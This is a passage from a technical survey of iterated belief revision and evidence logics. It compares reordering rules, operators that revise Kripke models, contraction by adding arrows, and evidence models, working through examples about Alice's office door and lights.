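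The reply requires the agent to start with a ranking of every possible sequence of reports, and the agent then does nothing except condition on that ranking. Pacuit and colleagues concede that one could deny that this is a truly dynamic model of belief change. A modeller can also adjust the ranking to produce almost any answer, and Pacuit and colleagues call the probabilities in their own third model "gerrymandered". The worlds should include the sources, but a model that includes them is convincing only to the extent that there are independent reasons for its ranking.

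### Does the latest message deserve priority?

Lexicographic upgrade gave the right answer about the coins partly by luck, because the most reliable observers spoke last. If the same five reports arrive in reverse order, the first pair speaks last, and the agent believes that both coins are heads. In the independent model, HT is still the most plausible world, because the penalties for errors add up to the same total in any order.

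Booth and Meyer trace the problem to Recalcitrance, the property that an agent keeps the earlier of two messages whenever they are logically compatible. The agent's other beliefs have no influence on whether it keeps the earlier message. That is unreasonable when a message comes from a weaker source than the beliefs it overrides, as the local person's rule did in the wildlife park. It is also unreasonable when messages arrive out of order, for example when a letter written before a phone call is delivered after it.

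Yet giving older information more weight can be worse. Suppose an agent using restrained revision would disbelieve β after learning α and also after learning ¬α. Then, as Booth and Meyer prove, learning α, ¬α and β in turn leaves it with the same beliefs as learning only α and β.

For example, Alice doesn't know whether her colleague Ben is in the office, and she believes there has been no power cut. She hears that Ben is in, then that he is out, and finally that there has been a power cut. Under restrained revision, she now believes that Ben is in. The first message broke the tie between the two worlds with a power cut in favour of the one where Ben is in. The second didn't change their order, because it moved only the best world where Ben is out, which has no power cut. If the second message was a correction, she should believe that Ben is out, as she does under lexicographic upgrade. If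 the two messages were equally good and neither corrected the other, she should have no view, which is the result of conservative upgrade and of Shenoy's rule with equal weights.

### Contradictory messages from one source

If one source sends the messages p, q, ¬p and ¬q in turn, an agent who uses deletion or any of the four reorderings updates on each message without questioning the source. Pacuit notes that a rational agent may instead treat the sequence as evidence that the source is unreliable. He doesn't model this, but it is easy to do with ranks.

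Alice's four worlds have their usual ranks of 0, 1, 2 and 2, and we split each into two versions. In one, the source is reliable, and each message that is false in that world raises the version's rank by 3. In the other, the source may send any message, so no message raises the rank, but the version starts 3 ranks higher because Alice initially trusts the source. The source then sends three messages.

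| Messages so far | Lowest rank if the source is reliable | Lowest rank if it is unreliable | Alice believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (w1) | 3 (w1) | locked, lights off |
| "Unlocked" | 1 (w2) | 3 (w1) | unlocked, lights off |
| "Unlocked", "lights on" | 2 (w4) | 3 (w1) | unlocked, lights on |
| "Unlocked", "lights on", "locked" | 5 (w3 and w4) | 3 (w1) | locked, lights off, source unreliable |

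After the third message, Alice stops trusting the source and returns to her original beliefs. She gives up her belief that the lights are on, although no message contradicted it. Under lexicographic upgrade, she would believe that the door is locked and the lights are on.

Her change of mind violates CR2 if we consider only the facts about the office. Before the third message, w4 was ahead of w2. Afterwards w2 is ahead, though "locked" is false in both. The change seems reasonable, because the third message gave her evidence about whether the source of her belief about the lights was reliable. An agent that always obeyed CR2 on the factual worlds could not take such evidence into account.

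### Which epistemic states can a rule reach?

Paolo Liberatore, in *Iterated belief revision* (2025), has a name for revisions that erase beliefs the evidence doesn't mention: "epiphanic". One of his examples is an agent who thinks Mario more likely to come from Brighton than from London, and begins to doubt this on learning that Mario is a pathological liar. Liberatore's main proposal is a different way to judge rules. Postulates constrain what a rule must do with particular evidence. He asks what it can do, that is, which plausibility orders some sequence of messages can lead to from a given start. He calls these powers abilities:

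- A rule is learnable if it can turn the flat order, in which all worlds are tied, into any other.
- It is correcting if it can reverse the order of any two worlds, and damascan if it can reverse a whole order.
- It is equating if it can make two worlds tied that were not, and amnesic if it can return any order to the flat one.
- It is dogmatic if it can reach a state in which the agent believes something and finds everything else equally implausible.
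- It is plastic if it can turn any order into any other except the flat one.

Lexicographic upgrade is learnable. To reach a target order from the flat order, the agent first learns that the actual world isn't in the target's least plausible group, then that it isn't in the two least plausible groups, and so on. Reaching Alice's original order takes only two messages, "the lights are off" and then "the door is locked and the lights are off".

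But lexicographic upgrade is not equating. Each upgrade either puts one of two worlds strictly ahead or keeps their old order. Once an agent considers one world more plausible than the other, further messages can reverse that ranking, but no sequence of messages can make the two tied. The same argument applies to restrained revision.

Full meet revision, which keeps only two levels of plausibility, has the opposite strengths. It can equate worlds and reach dogmatic states, but it cannot reverse a whole order. "Very radical" revision is plastic. It puts the φ-worlds first in their old order and ties all the rest, as Camargo's policy \*4 does. If Alice revises this way by "the door is unlocked and the lights are on" and then by "the lights are off", w1 and w2 end up tied, so she has no view on whether the door is unlocked.

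Very radical revision does well on abilities but violates CR2, one of the Darwiche-Pearl conditions. Liberatore doesn't treat either result as decisive, since the same ability can be necessary in one application and useless or harmful in another. For example, an agent exploring an unknown subject needs to be able to learn from nothing, but amnesia is useless to an agent that must never lose its record.

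His test is also lenient, because a rule has an ability if some sequence of messages leads to the required state, however odd those messages are. Alice lost her view about the door only because she first accepted a message about something else that erased the difference between w1 and w2. Two equally good witnesses who disagree would give her a better reason to lose it. Shenoy's rule handles that case directly, without violating CR2.

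## Can an accessibility relation be revised without a plausibility order?

Alice could recover from a mistaken belief because her order or her ranks gave every world a place, including the worlds she had stopped considering. A plain Kripke model has only arrows to the worlds an agent considers possible, and it doesn't compare the others. Yet programs for epistemic planning, which work out what several agents will believe after a series of actions, usually store everyone's beliefs in one such model because they can change it efficiently after each action. If the evidence φ contradicts an agent's beliefs, φ is false in every world the agent's arrows reach, so a rule for revising the arrows has to find φ-worlds elsewhere.

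### Three ways to come to believe φ

In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Thielscher and Son (2026) revise a Kripke model by the formula "agent a believes φ", where φ is factual. This revision represents agent a coming to believe φ, not getting evidence that it already does.

Thielscher and Son adapt the AGM postulates in two ways. First, they compare models only by each agent's factual beliefs. Every sentence is either true or false at the actual world of a Kripke model, so the sentences true in one model can never be a proper subset of those true in another. Second, because the sentences true at a world are always consistent, they apply the Consistency postulate to the agent's beliefs, requiring the agent to have at least one accessible world after the revision.

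Expanding one agent's beliefs with φ adds a new actual world with the same facts as the old one. The agent's arrows from this world lead only to copies of the accessible worlds where φ is true, and its arrows from those copies also lead only to φ-worlds. The old model stays in place because other agents' beliefs may depend on it. Unlike a public announcement, expansion doesn't require φ to be true. But if the agent believed that φ was false, it has no arrows from the new actual world and believes everything, as Alice did after deletion.

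The first remedy is a full-meet operator. If the agent doesn't believe ¬φ, the operator expands the model by φ. If the agent does, the operator first replaces the model with one of total ignorance, with one world for every combination of facts, and with arrows from each world to every world. It then expands that model by φ. If Alice believes that her door is locked and the lights are off, and she hears that the door is unlocked, she no longer has any belief about whether the lights are off.

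The other two operators use event models that can also change facts. The evidence φ is a conjunction of literals, which are basic sentences or their negations. The world u ⋆ φ is obtained from u by changing as little as possible to make φ true. Background rules such as "if p, then q" may force further changes. Without such rules, u ⋆ φ makes the literals in φ true and changes nothing else.

- The operator \*ev expands if the agent doesn't believe ¬φ. If it does, \*ev replaces each accessible world u with u ⋆ φ.
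- The operator \*rb replaces each accessible world u with u ⋆ φ in every case. Worlds where φ was already true stay as they were.

Both change only the worlds that the agent considers possible, not the facts of the actual world. In Alice's case, both turn "locked, lights off" into "unlocked, lights off", so she still believes the lights are off without needing a plausibility order.

However, the event models can make an introspective agent wrong about her own beliefs. Arrows from the altered worlds lead to the unaltered ones, so after revising by \*ev or \*rb, Alice believes that her door is unlocked but also believes that she believes it is locked. Her introspection was perfect before the revision, and now she is as wrong about her own beliefs as the biased employer. The adapted postulates don't rule this out because they compare only factual beliefs. For an introspective agent, the repair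 is to have the arrow from the event that alters the worlds lead back to that event, instead of to the event in which nothing happens.

### Do the theorems hold?

Thielscher and Son rate the operators in five theorems. The last column of this table gives the result of applying their definitions to one agent with consistent beliefs and no background rules.

| Operator | Rating in the theorems | Result for one agent without background rules |
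|---|---|---|
| Full meet | All the AGM postulates (Theorem 1). DP1, DP3, DP4 and half of DP2, but not the whole of DP2, and not Independence (Theorem 2). | Both theorems hold. |
| \*ev | All the AGM postulates (Theorem 3). For single literals, DP3, and with some conditions DP1, DP2, DP4 and Independence (Theorem 4). | Subexpansion fails, against Theorem 3. |
| \*rb | Every postulate (Theorem 5). | Vacuity and Subexpansion fail, and so does DP2 for conjunctions, against Theorem 5. |

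The conditions in Theorem 4 are that the first message doesn't lead the agent to reject the second (for DP1), that the agent already has a view on the matter (for DP2), and that its initial beliefs are consistent (for DP4 and Independence).

The full-meet operator violates DP2 because it discards too many beliefs. If Alice hears that her door is unlocked and then that it is locked after all, she ends up with no view about the lights. Had she heard only that the door was locked, she would have kept her belief that they were off. The operator still satisfies half of DP2, which guarantees that hearing the first message before the second never gives her extra beliefs.

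A small example refutes Theorem 5. Suppose Alice remembers that she either locked the door (p) and turned off the lights (q) or did neither. Her accessible worlds are therefore (p, q) and (¬p, ¬q). She then learns that the door is locked.

1. She didn't believe ¬p, so Vacuity requires her to keep every factual belief that expansion would give her.
2. Expansion removes the arrow to (¬p, ¬q) and leaves (p, q), so she would believe that the lights are off.
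3. The operator \*rb keeps (p, q) and changes (¬p, ¬q) into (p, ¬q). She has no view about the lights.

She has even lost her old belief that the door is locked if and only if the lights are off, which the evidence didn't contradict. The proof of Theorem 5 in the appendix relies on two claims about single worlds. The first is that φ is true in u ⋆ φ, and the second is that if ψ is true there too, then changing u to fit both φ and ψ gives the same world. Both claims are correct, and they establish the AGM postulates for an agent with exactly one accessible world. But the proof doesn't discuss Vacuity, which can fail when there are several accessible worlds, because expansion drops some of them while \*rb keeps them all in altered form.

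The failure in Theorem 3 involves a different postulate, since \*ev does expand when the evidence is compatible with the agent's beliefs. Suppose Alice believes that her door is unlocked (¬p) and that she either turned off both the lights (q) and the heater (r) or left both on. Her accessible worlds are (¬p, q, r) and (¬p, ¬q, ¬r).

| Evidence | Accessible worlds afterwards | View about the heater |
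|---|---|---|
| p, by \*ev | (p, q, r) and (p, ¬q, ¬r) | none |
| p by \*ev, then expansion by q | (p, q, r) | off |
| "p and q" together, by \*ev | (p, q, r) and (p, q, ¬r) | none |

After learning p, Alice doesn't rule out q, so Subexpansion requires that learning "p and q" together give her every belief in the middle row, including the belief that the heater is off, but it doesn't. The appendix proof covers only the worlds where q is true once p has been added. It correctly shows that these worlds end up the same either way, but it omits the world where the lights were on, which learning "p and q" changes to (p, q, ¬r). The operator \*rb violates Subexpansion in the same example.

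\*rb violates DP2, but this is less damaging. If Alice starts with (p, q), learns "the door is unlocked and the lights are on" and then learns that the door is locked, \*rb leaves her believing that the lights are on. DP2 requires her to believe that they are off. Stalnaker would favor the result of \*rb, because the later message corrected only part of the earlier one. For single literals without background rules, \*rb satisfies DP1 to DP4 and Independence.

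### Reports about a fixed world and news of a changed one

These failures have a common cause, which Katsuno and Mendelzon identified in 1991. According to *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), belief revision adds information about a system on the assumption that it hasn't changed, while belief update adds information about how it has changed. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) describes the two calculations in terms of distance. Revision selects the φ-worlds closest to the agent's accessible worlds taken together, while update selects the φ-worlds closest to each accessible world separately.

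Alice's two moods show why both are needed. Suppose a colleague tells her, "I checked, and you did lock your door." She must have been in her careful mood, so she should conclude that the lights are off. Now suppose the colleague instead says, "I've just locked your door." She learns nothing about her mood from this. The door is now locked either way, but the lights are off if she was careful and still on if she was careless, so she should have no view about the lights.

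The operator \*rb is an update operator, so it gives the answer that suits the second message for both messages. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* notes that update distributes over "or", so updating "careful or careless" gives the disjunction of the results of updating "careful" and updating "careless". *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) identifies one of the update postulates as the one that expresses this world-by-world character. Such an operator must violate Vacuity, which requires the agent to drop the worlds that conflict with the evidence when some of its other worlds do not.

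The operator \*ev revises when the evidence is compatible with the agent's beliefs and updates when it isn't. Subexpansion fails because it can compare an update followed by an expansion with a single update. In the heater example, Alice first updates by p and then expands by q, which removes a world. When she learns both at once, she only updates, which removes no worlds.

When the evidence contradicts the agent's beliefs, altering worlds one at a time also wrongly assumes that a mistake about one fact is never a sign of a mistake about another. If Alice locks the door and turns off the lights in a single routine, she should infer from an unlocked door that she skipped the routine and left the lights on. An order can represent this by ranking "unlocked, lights on" ahead of "unlocked, lights off", but the operation ⋆ always changes "locked, lights off" into "unlocked, lights off". Background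 rules cannot replace the order, because they hold without exception and would rule out a careless evening on which she did only one of the two.

Update has limits even when the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern argue that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version depends on several strong assumptions that may restrict its use in artificial intelligence.

### Bringing back a possibility

Belardinelli and Zhang also change the arrows, but to model contraction, the AGM operation that removes a belief. In a variant of their story about Alice, who believes that her office door is closed, Bob tells her only that the door might be open. She should stop believing that it is closed without coming to believe that it is open.

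They write [÷φ]ψ for "ψ is true after a public announcement that φ might be false". The announcement changes the arrows as follows, at each world w:

- If the agent believes φ at w, add an arrow from w to every world in the model where φ is false.
- If the agent doesn't believe φ at w, leave the arrows from w unchanged.

The model for Alice's story has one world where the door is closed and one where it is open, and at first all her arrows lead to the closed-door world. Bob's remark adds an arrow from each world to the open-door world, so she now considers both worlds possible. The condition in the rule exempts agents who already considered φ possibly false, because adding every world where φ is false to their possibilities would make them lose beliefs for no reason.

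This operation has a complete logic with reduction axioms like those for upgrades. Let Aχ mean that χ is true in every world of the model. The axiom for belief is:

[÷φ]Bψ ↔ B[÷φ]ψ ∧ (Bφ → A(¬φ → [÷φ]ψ))

After the announcement, the agent believes ψ if and only if two conditions held beforehand. First, the agent believed that ψ would be true after the announcement. Second, if the agent believed φ, then ψ would be true after the announcement in every world where φ is false.

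### Is this beyond plausibility models?

Belardinelli and Zhang argue that plausibility models cannot capture Bob's hedged remark. Before the remark, Alice considers the closed-door world more plausible than the open-door world, and after it she should consider them equally plausible. They prove that no plausibility event model, applied with Baltag and Smets's priority rule, turns the first order into the second, or into any model where the same sentences are true as in the second.

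Under the priority rule, two world-event pairs can tie only if their events are tied and their worlds were already tied. Alice's worlds weren't tied, so each closed-door pair is strictly more or strictly less plausible than each open-door pair. The most plausible pairs therefore all have a closed door or all have an open one, and she believes the door is closed or believes it is open. Their own proof shows that if Alice had no view at any updated world, each open-door pair would have a strictly more plausible open-door pair, and so on without end, which a plausibility order forbids.

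The theorem is correct, but it limits the priority rule, not plausibility models. The tied order is a plausibility model, and Belardinelli and Zhang grant that the plausibility approach can represent some contractions. Lexicographic upgrade cannot tie two worlds either, as Liberatore showed with the "equating" test. Numerical ranks can produce ties, as when a single mild message under Shenoy's rule left Alice with no view about her door.

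Belardinelli and Zhang's other argument is stronger. A model with a single order cannot represent the employer who is wrong about their own beliefs, while contraction by arrows works on any accessibility relation. But they point out that the more general event models they build on the same idea can leave a fully introspective agent unsure of its own beliefs, and they don't yet know which event models avoid this.

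### Which AGM properties survive?

Belardinelli and Zhang translate the AGM postulates for contraction into their logic and add the requirement that consistent beliefs stay consistent.

| Property | What it requires when the agent contracts by φ | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The agent believes what follows from its remaining beliefs. | always |
| Extensionality | Equivalent sentences lead to the same result. | always |
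| Consistency | Consistent beliefs stay consistent. | always |
| Success | The agent stops believing φ, unless φ is true in every world. | factual φ, and some others |
| Inclusion | The agent gains no beliefs. | factual beliefs |
| Conjunctive Inclusion | If giving up "φ and ψ" costs the agent φ, it keeps at least as much when it gives up φ alone. | factual φ and factual beliefs |
| Conjunctive Overlap | What survives giving up φ and also survives giving up ψ survives giving up "φ and ψ". | factual beliefs |
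| Vacuity | If the agent doesn't believe φ, nothing changes. | if no agent believes φ at any world |
| Recovery | Adding φ again restores the old beliefs. | not in general |

Most of the failures come from beliefs about beliefs. After Bob's remark, Alice believes that she doesn't believe her door is closed. She didn't believe this before, so Inclusion fails. Success fails if Bob tells her, "You might have a false belief that your door is closed." At first she believes that she has no such false belief. The announcement is meant to make her doubt this, but it adds an arrow to the open-door world, which leaves her with no belief about whether the door is closed. She still believes that she has no false belief about it. Bob's sentence is the counterpart, for contraction, of the Moore sentence.

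The loss of Vacuity and Recovery matters less for a single introspective agent. Such an agent has the same beliefs at every world it considers possible, so if it doesn't believe φ, the announcement adds no arrows at any of those worlds and none of its beliefs change. Belardinelli and Zhang reject Recovery because contracting by φ and then expanding by φ may not restore the original model. But if φ is factual, the agent does recover all its factual beliefs, because contraction adds only worlds where φ is false and expansion removes exactly those worlds.

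A more serious fault is that the rule can remove Alice's beliefs about facts Bob never mentioned. If, among her four worlds, her arrows lead only to "locked, lights off" and Bob says that the door might be unlocked, the rule adds arrows to both unlocked-door worlds. The lights are on in one of them, so Alice also loses her belief that they are off. The reduction axiom gives the same result, since she keeps that belief only if the lights are off in every world where the door is unlocked.

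Belardinelli and Zhang discuss a case of this kind, in which Alice also believes there will be a department meeting in the afternoon. Clark, who is with her, is unsure about both the door and the meeting, but believes that she is right about each. After Bob's remark, Clark should still be sure that Alice has a view about the meeting, but think that she may now be undecided about the door. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no single announcement of the form [÷φ] has this effect.

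They suggest two remedies. The first is to add only those worlds where φ is false that fit the agent's background knowledge or "entrenched" beliefs. The second is a generalised event model with another set of arrows between events, marking possibilities that an event opens up whatever the agent believed before. With these arrows, an event can open "door open, meeting on" to an agent who believes the meeting is on and "door open, no meeting" to one who doesn't. Both remedies require the modeller to specify which of the worlds where φ is false the agent should reconsider, because the arrows of the original model don't contain that information.

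### Worlds to return to

An earlier paper by Caridroit, Konieczny and colleagues, *Private Expansion and Revision in Multi-Agent Settings*, revises KD45 models when one agent privately receives factual evidence φ. If the agent considers φ possible, it keeps its accessible φ-worlds. Otherwise, the paper applies an ordinary AGM revision operator, supplied from outside the model, to the agent's factual beliefs and builds new accessible worlds from the result. Each new world has arrows to all the others, so the agent remains introspective, unlike an agent revised by \*ev. The paper proves that its operators satisfy a full set of AGM postulates adapted to several agents.

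Their example uses Dalal's operator, which counts how many facts differ between worlds and keeps the φ-worlds with the smallest distance from any world the agent considered possible. This repairs the heater example. When Alice learns "p and q", (p, q, r) differs from one of her old worlds in a single fact, while (p, q, ¬r) differs from all of them in at least two. Only (p, q, r) remains, so she believes that the heater is off. \*ev could not compare these two worlds because it revises world by world. Dalal's distances give an order on all worlds, which the operator recomputes from the agent's current beliefs at each revision.

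In Aucher's *Generalizing AGM to a multi-agent setting* (2010), a belief set corresponds to all the Kripke models that fit a set of sentences about beliefs, instead of just one. Thielscher and Son describe this work as the only earlier systematic study of both the AGM and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for several agents. The AGM postulates apply almost directly, and according to the abstract of *Internal models and private multi-agent belief revision*, an earlier paper on the approach, all the results of AGM theory carry over. Caridroit and colleagues note that the result of a revision is a set of "multi-agent possible worlds", each of which also describes what the other agents believe. Such a set doesn't help a planner that has to carry a single model from one action to the next.

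A background operator that starts from the agent's current beliefs handles only a single revision. Suppose Alice and a cleaner use the same rule. Alice believes that the lights are off and has no view about whether the door is locked. The cleaner thinks that either the door is unlocked and the lights are off, or the door is locked and the lights are on. Both hear that the door is unlocked, and then that it is locked after all.

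| | Alice | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible worlds at first | locked, off; unlocked, off | unlocked, off; locked, on |
| After "unlocked", by Inclusion and Vacuity | unlocked, off | unlocked, off |
| After "locked", by DP2 | locked, off | locked, on |

DP2 requires each to have the beliefs that "locked" alone would have produced, so they must disagree about the lights. But after the first message they have the same accessible world, so any rule that uses only the facts in the accessible worlds must revise both in the same way. No such rule can satisfy Inclusion, Vacuity and DP2 together, even when the evidence is a single literal. The argument is a variant of Freund and Lehmann's objection to revising belief sets.

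Each operator avoids the contradiction by violating one of the postulates. Under \*ev, the cleaner revises "unlocked, lights off" into "locked, lights off" and is now wrong about the lights, which violates DP2. Caridroit and colleagues' operators satisfy Inclusion and Vacuity, so they also violate DP2. Under \*rb, the cleaner changes the second possibility to "unlocked, lights on" instead of dropping it, which keeps the two people distinguishable and satisfies DP2 but violates Vacuity. With a plausibility order, the cleaner can set "locked, lights on" aside when the first message arrives and still rank it ahead of "locked, lights off" when the correction comes.

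Thielscher and Son do without a plausibility order, which they present as a difference from Baltag and Smets, whose plausibility relations fix in advance how agents will revise their beliefs. But Thielscher and Son also suggest that meeting the Darwiche-Pearl postulates might require an order after all, one that ranks whole Kripke models.

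## How can the evidence itself be represented?

A plausibility order ranks Alice's worlds but does not include her reasons. The same order could come from one good witness, several poor ones or a hunch. Evidence models include these reasons. Van Benthem and Pacuit (2011), in *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief*, present them as a middle way between an order on worlds and a word-for-word list of the messages an agent has received.

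### Evidence as sets of worlds

An evidence model has a set W of worlds and a family of pieces of evidence. Each piece is the set of worlds that fit what some source reports. No piece is empty, so no single report contradicts itself. The whole set W is always a piece and stands for having no information. A piece need not contain the actual world, since sources can be wrong, and two pieces may have no world in common. The pieces may vary from world to world, but here they are the same at every world. Until further notice, W is also finite.

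Suppose Alice cannot remember leaving her office and relies on three reports. A colleague says the door is locked, a guard says it is unlocked, and a passer-by says the lights are off. With the same four worlds as before (w1 locked and off, w2 unlocked and off, w3 locked and on, w4 unlocked and on), her pieces of evidence are {w1, w3}, {w2, w4}, {w1, w2} and W, the set of all four worlds.

An agent has evidence for φ if φ is true throughout some piece, so Alice has evidence that the door is locked and evidence that it isn't. Her beliefs depend on all the pieces together:

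1. Collect as many pieces as possible that still have a world in common. Such a collection is maximal if no other piece fits with it.
2. For each maximal collection, find the worlds that its pieces share.
3. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds found in this way.

Alice has two maximal collections. One contains the colleague's and the passer-by's reports, which share only w1, and the other contains the guard's and the passer-by's reports, which share only w2. She therefore believes that the lights are off and has no view about the door. Her evidence still contains the contradiction between the colleague's and the guard's reports, but she doesn't end up believing everything.

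An agent can have evidence for two propositions without having evidence for their conjunction. Alice has evidence for "locked" and evidence for "lights off", but none for "locked and lights off", because no piece of evidence contains only w1. She has to combine two reports to get it.

### From evidence to an order

The pieces of evidence order the worlds by plausibility, with w ≤ v if every piece that contains v also contains w. One world is strictly more plausible than another if it fits all the evidence the other fits and at least one further piece. For Alice, w1 is more plausible than w3, since both fit the colleague's report but only w1 fits the passer-by's. Likewise, w2 is more plausible than w4.

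Because w1 fits only the colleague's report and w2 fits only the guard's, neither w1 ≤ w2 nor w2 ≤ w1 holds, and the two worlds are incomparable. Two worlds are tied, by contrast, when they belong to exactly the same pieces of evidence. When worlds can be incomparable, the most plausible ones are those with no world strictly ahead of them, here w1 and w2. Van Benthem and Pacuit show that an agent's plain and conditional beliefs are the same whether one calculates them from the pieces or from this order.

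When some worlds are incomparable, belief revision can violate the AGM postulates. Suppose Alice now learns that she either did both things or forgot both, which is true in w1 and w4. This doesn't contradict her beliefs, because she had left w1 open, so Vacuity requires her to keep believing that the lights are off. But w1 and w4 are incomparable, since w4 fits the guard's report and w1 doesn't. She therefore has to leave both open, and she stops believing that the lights are off.

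Fiutek (2013), in *Playing with Knowledge and Belief*, describes a choice between plausibility models, which satisfy all the AGM postulates but allow only consistent evidence, and evidence models, which allow conflicting evidence but break some of the postulates. Her "justification models" are meant to avoid this choice, and some versions count or weigh the evidence. If Alice counts reports, she ranks w1 first because it fits two of the three and w4 fits only one, so she keeps her belief. Ranking worlds by the number of reports they fit always gives a total order, which restores the postulates. But suspending judgment seems better than counting if the guard's report deserves more weight than the other two together, or if she has no idea how reliable any of the sources is.

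The definition of safe belief as truth in every world at least as plausible as the actual one also has to change. If w1 is the actual world, only w1 is at least as plausible, so Alice would "safely believe" that the door is locked even though she doesn't believe it. Van Benthem and Pacuit therefore require φ to be true in every world that is not strictly less plausible than the actual one.

### Changing the evidence

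Evidence models allow more kinds of change than an order does. Van Benthem and Pacuit define these:

- Hard evidence for φ deletes the worlds where φ is false, cuts every piece down to its φ-worlds and discards any piece left empty.
- Adding φ makes the set of φ-worlds a new piece, on a par with the others.
- Removing φ discards every piece in which φ is true throughout.
- Upgrading by φ, a way of modifying the pieces, puts all the φ-worlds into every piece and also adds the set of φ-worlds as a piece.
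- Combining adds the overlap of any pieces that have worlds in common.

Hard evidence for φ can be treated as three simpler steps: adding φ as evidence, removing the evidence for ¬φ, and building φ into each remaining piece of evidence.

We can compare these changes with reorderings using Alice's original order, which puts w1 first, then w2, then w3 and w4 tied. This order comes from the nested pieces of evidence {w1} ("locked and lights off"), {w1, w2} ("lights off") and W (the trivial piece). Alice then receives a message that the door is unlocked.

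If she only adds the message as a piece of evidence, w1 and w2 become incomparable. She still believes that the lights are off but has no view about the door, so Success fails. Adding evidence only commits her to weighing it alongside the old evidence. In *Tracking Information*, van Benthem shows that adding φ always matches an operation on the order that he calls a suggestion. It removes w ≤ v wherever φ is true in v and false in w, and changes nothing else.

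Under the reduction axiom for adding φ, the agent believes a factual ψ afterwards if it already believed ψ given φ, and if ψ is true in the worlds shared by each maximal collection that rules φ out. Van Benthem later simplified these conditions to "the agent believed ψ given φ, and believed ψ". The simplified law is wrong for an agent whose only evidence is W. Such an agent has no belief about the door, but after adding "unlocked" it believes that the door is unlocked.

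Van Benthem and Pacuit note that their upgrade is "somewhat similar" to lexicographic upgrade. Both put the φ-worlds first, but Van Benthem and Pacuit's upgrade makes all the φ-worlds tie, because every piece of evidence now contains every φ-world. Alice ends up with w2 and w4 tied, so she loses her belief about the lights after the message about the door.

Van Benthem later found the operation on evidence that matches lexicographic upgrade exactly:

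1. Put all the φ-worlds into every piece that contains a world where φ is false.
2. For every old piece that contains φ-worlds, add the set of just those worlds as a new piece.

For Alice, the first step turns both {w1} and {w1, w2} into {w1, w2, w4} and leaves W alone. Every piece now contains both unlocked-door worlds, w2 and w4, so no piece ranks a locked-door world above either of them. The second step adds {w2}, from {w1, w2}, and {w2, w4}, from W. The piece {w2} restores the distinction between w2 and w4, and {w2, w4} puts both ahead of the locked-door worlds. World w2 is now in all four pieces, w4 in three of them, w1 in two and w3 only in W, which gives the lexicographic order w2, w4, w1, w3.

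| Change to the evidence | Effect on the derived order | Alice's order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard evidence ¬p | deletion | w2, w4 |
| Adding ¬p | suggestion | w1 and w2 incomparable in front, w4 behind w2, w3 behind all |
| Upgrading by ¬p | ¬p-worlds tied in front, the rest as before | w2 and w4 tied, w1, w3 |
| Van Benthem's two steps with ¬p | lexicographic upgrade | w2, w4, w1, w3 |
| Combining | none | unchanged |
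| Removing p | not a function of the order | w1 and w2 tied, then w3 and w4 tied |

### What the order leaves out

The last row of the table is a kind of contraction. Removing the evidence for "locked" discards {w1}, the only piece of evidence in which the door is locked in every world. Alice no longer has a belief about the door, but she still believes that the lights are off. Under Belardinelli and Zhang's rule, which adds arrows to every world where the door is unlocked, she lost both beliefs.

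Removing the evidence for a proposition doesn't always remove the belief in it, though. In an example from van Benthem and Pacuit, p is true only in the third of three worlds, and the agent's pieces of evidence are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Neither piece implies p, so removing the evidence for p changes nothing. The agent still believes p because the two pieces together leave only world 3.

Van Benthem calls a change to the evidence trackable if some operation on the order has the same effect. This requires that evidence models with the same derived order still have the same order as each other after the change. Removing evidence does not meet this condition, and his counterexample can be adapted to Alice's worlds. Suppose Alice has four reports, "locked", "unlocked", "lights off" and "lights on". A cleaner has the same four and two more, "she did both or neither" and "she did exactly one". For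 each of them all four worlds are incomparable, so they have the same order and the same (empty) opinions. If both then learn that the source of "lights off" made it up and remove that report, their orders differ.

- Alice has "locked", "unlocked" and "lights on" left. World w3 now fits everything that w1 fits and more, and w4 likewise beats w2, so she believes that the lights are on.
- The cleaner still has a report that w1 fits and w3 doesn't, and one that w2 fits and w4 doesn't. All four worlds remain incomparable, and the cleaner has no view.

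An order alone therefore cannot settle what an agent should believe when a source is discredited. But if the derived order on a finite model is total, it determines the pieces of evidence. Any piece that contains a world also contains every world at least as plausible, and for each step down in the order, some piece must contain all the worlds above the step and none below it, so the pieces are exactly W and the top segments of the order. The order loses information about the evidence only when the pieces are not nested.

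Combining pieces of evidence doesn't change the order of the worlds, but it does give the agent a new piece of evidence. An agent that has combined "locked" and "lights off" has a piece for their conjunction, so it may respond differently when one of the original reports is removed than an agent that hasn't combined them.

### Justified belief and knowledge

So far W has been finite. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2018) gives an infinite model in which the agent's beliefs are inconsistent. The worlds are the natural numbers, and for every n the agent has the piece of evidence "the number is at least n". Any finite selection of pieces has numbers in common, so all the pieces together count as one consistent collection. But no number is in every piece, so the set of shared worlds is empty and the agent believes everything.

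Alexandru Baltag, Nick Bezhanishvili, Aybüke Özgün and Sonja Smets used topology to develop a definition that avoids this. Sedlár (2026) sets out its core in *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*. The open sets are those one can build by taking overlaps of finitely many pieces of evidence, then unions of any number of those overlaps. An open set is dense if it overlaps with every non-empty open set, which means that no consistent evidence contradicts it. The agent has a coherent justification for φ if φ is true throughout some dense open set, and knows φ if such a set also contains the actual world.

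In the model of the natural numbers, every piece is dense. The agent oddly believes "at least n" for each n, but it never believes a contradiction, because any two dense open sets overlap. For finite models, the definition agrees with the earlier one. In the example of Alice's three reports, {w1, w2} is dense and open, so she believes that the lights are off. The set {w1} does not overlap the open set {w2}, so she has no justification for "locked".

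The extra clause for knowledge matters when a belief is true by luck. Let Alice's pieces of evidence again be {w1}, {w1, w2} and W, and let w3 be the actual world, where she locked the door but left the lights on. Every non-empty open set contains w1, so {w1} is dense and she justifiably believes that the door is locked. The belief is true but isn't knowledge, because the only piece that contains w3 is W, which rules nothing out. Her only reason for the belief was the report "locked and lights off", which is false.

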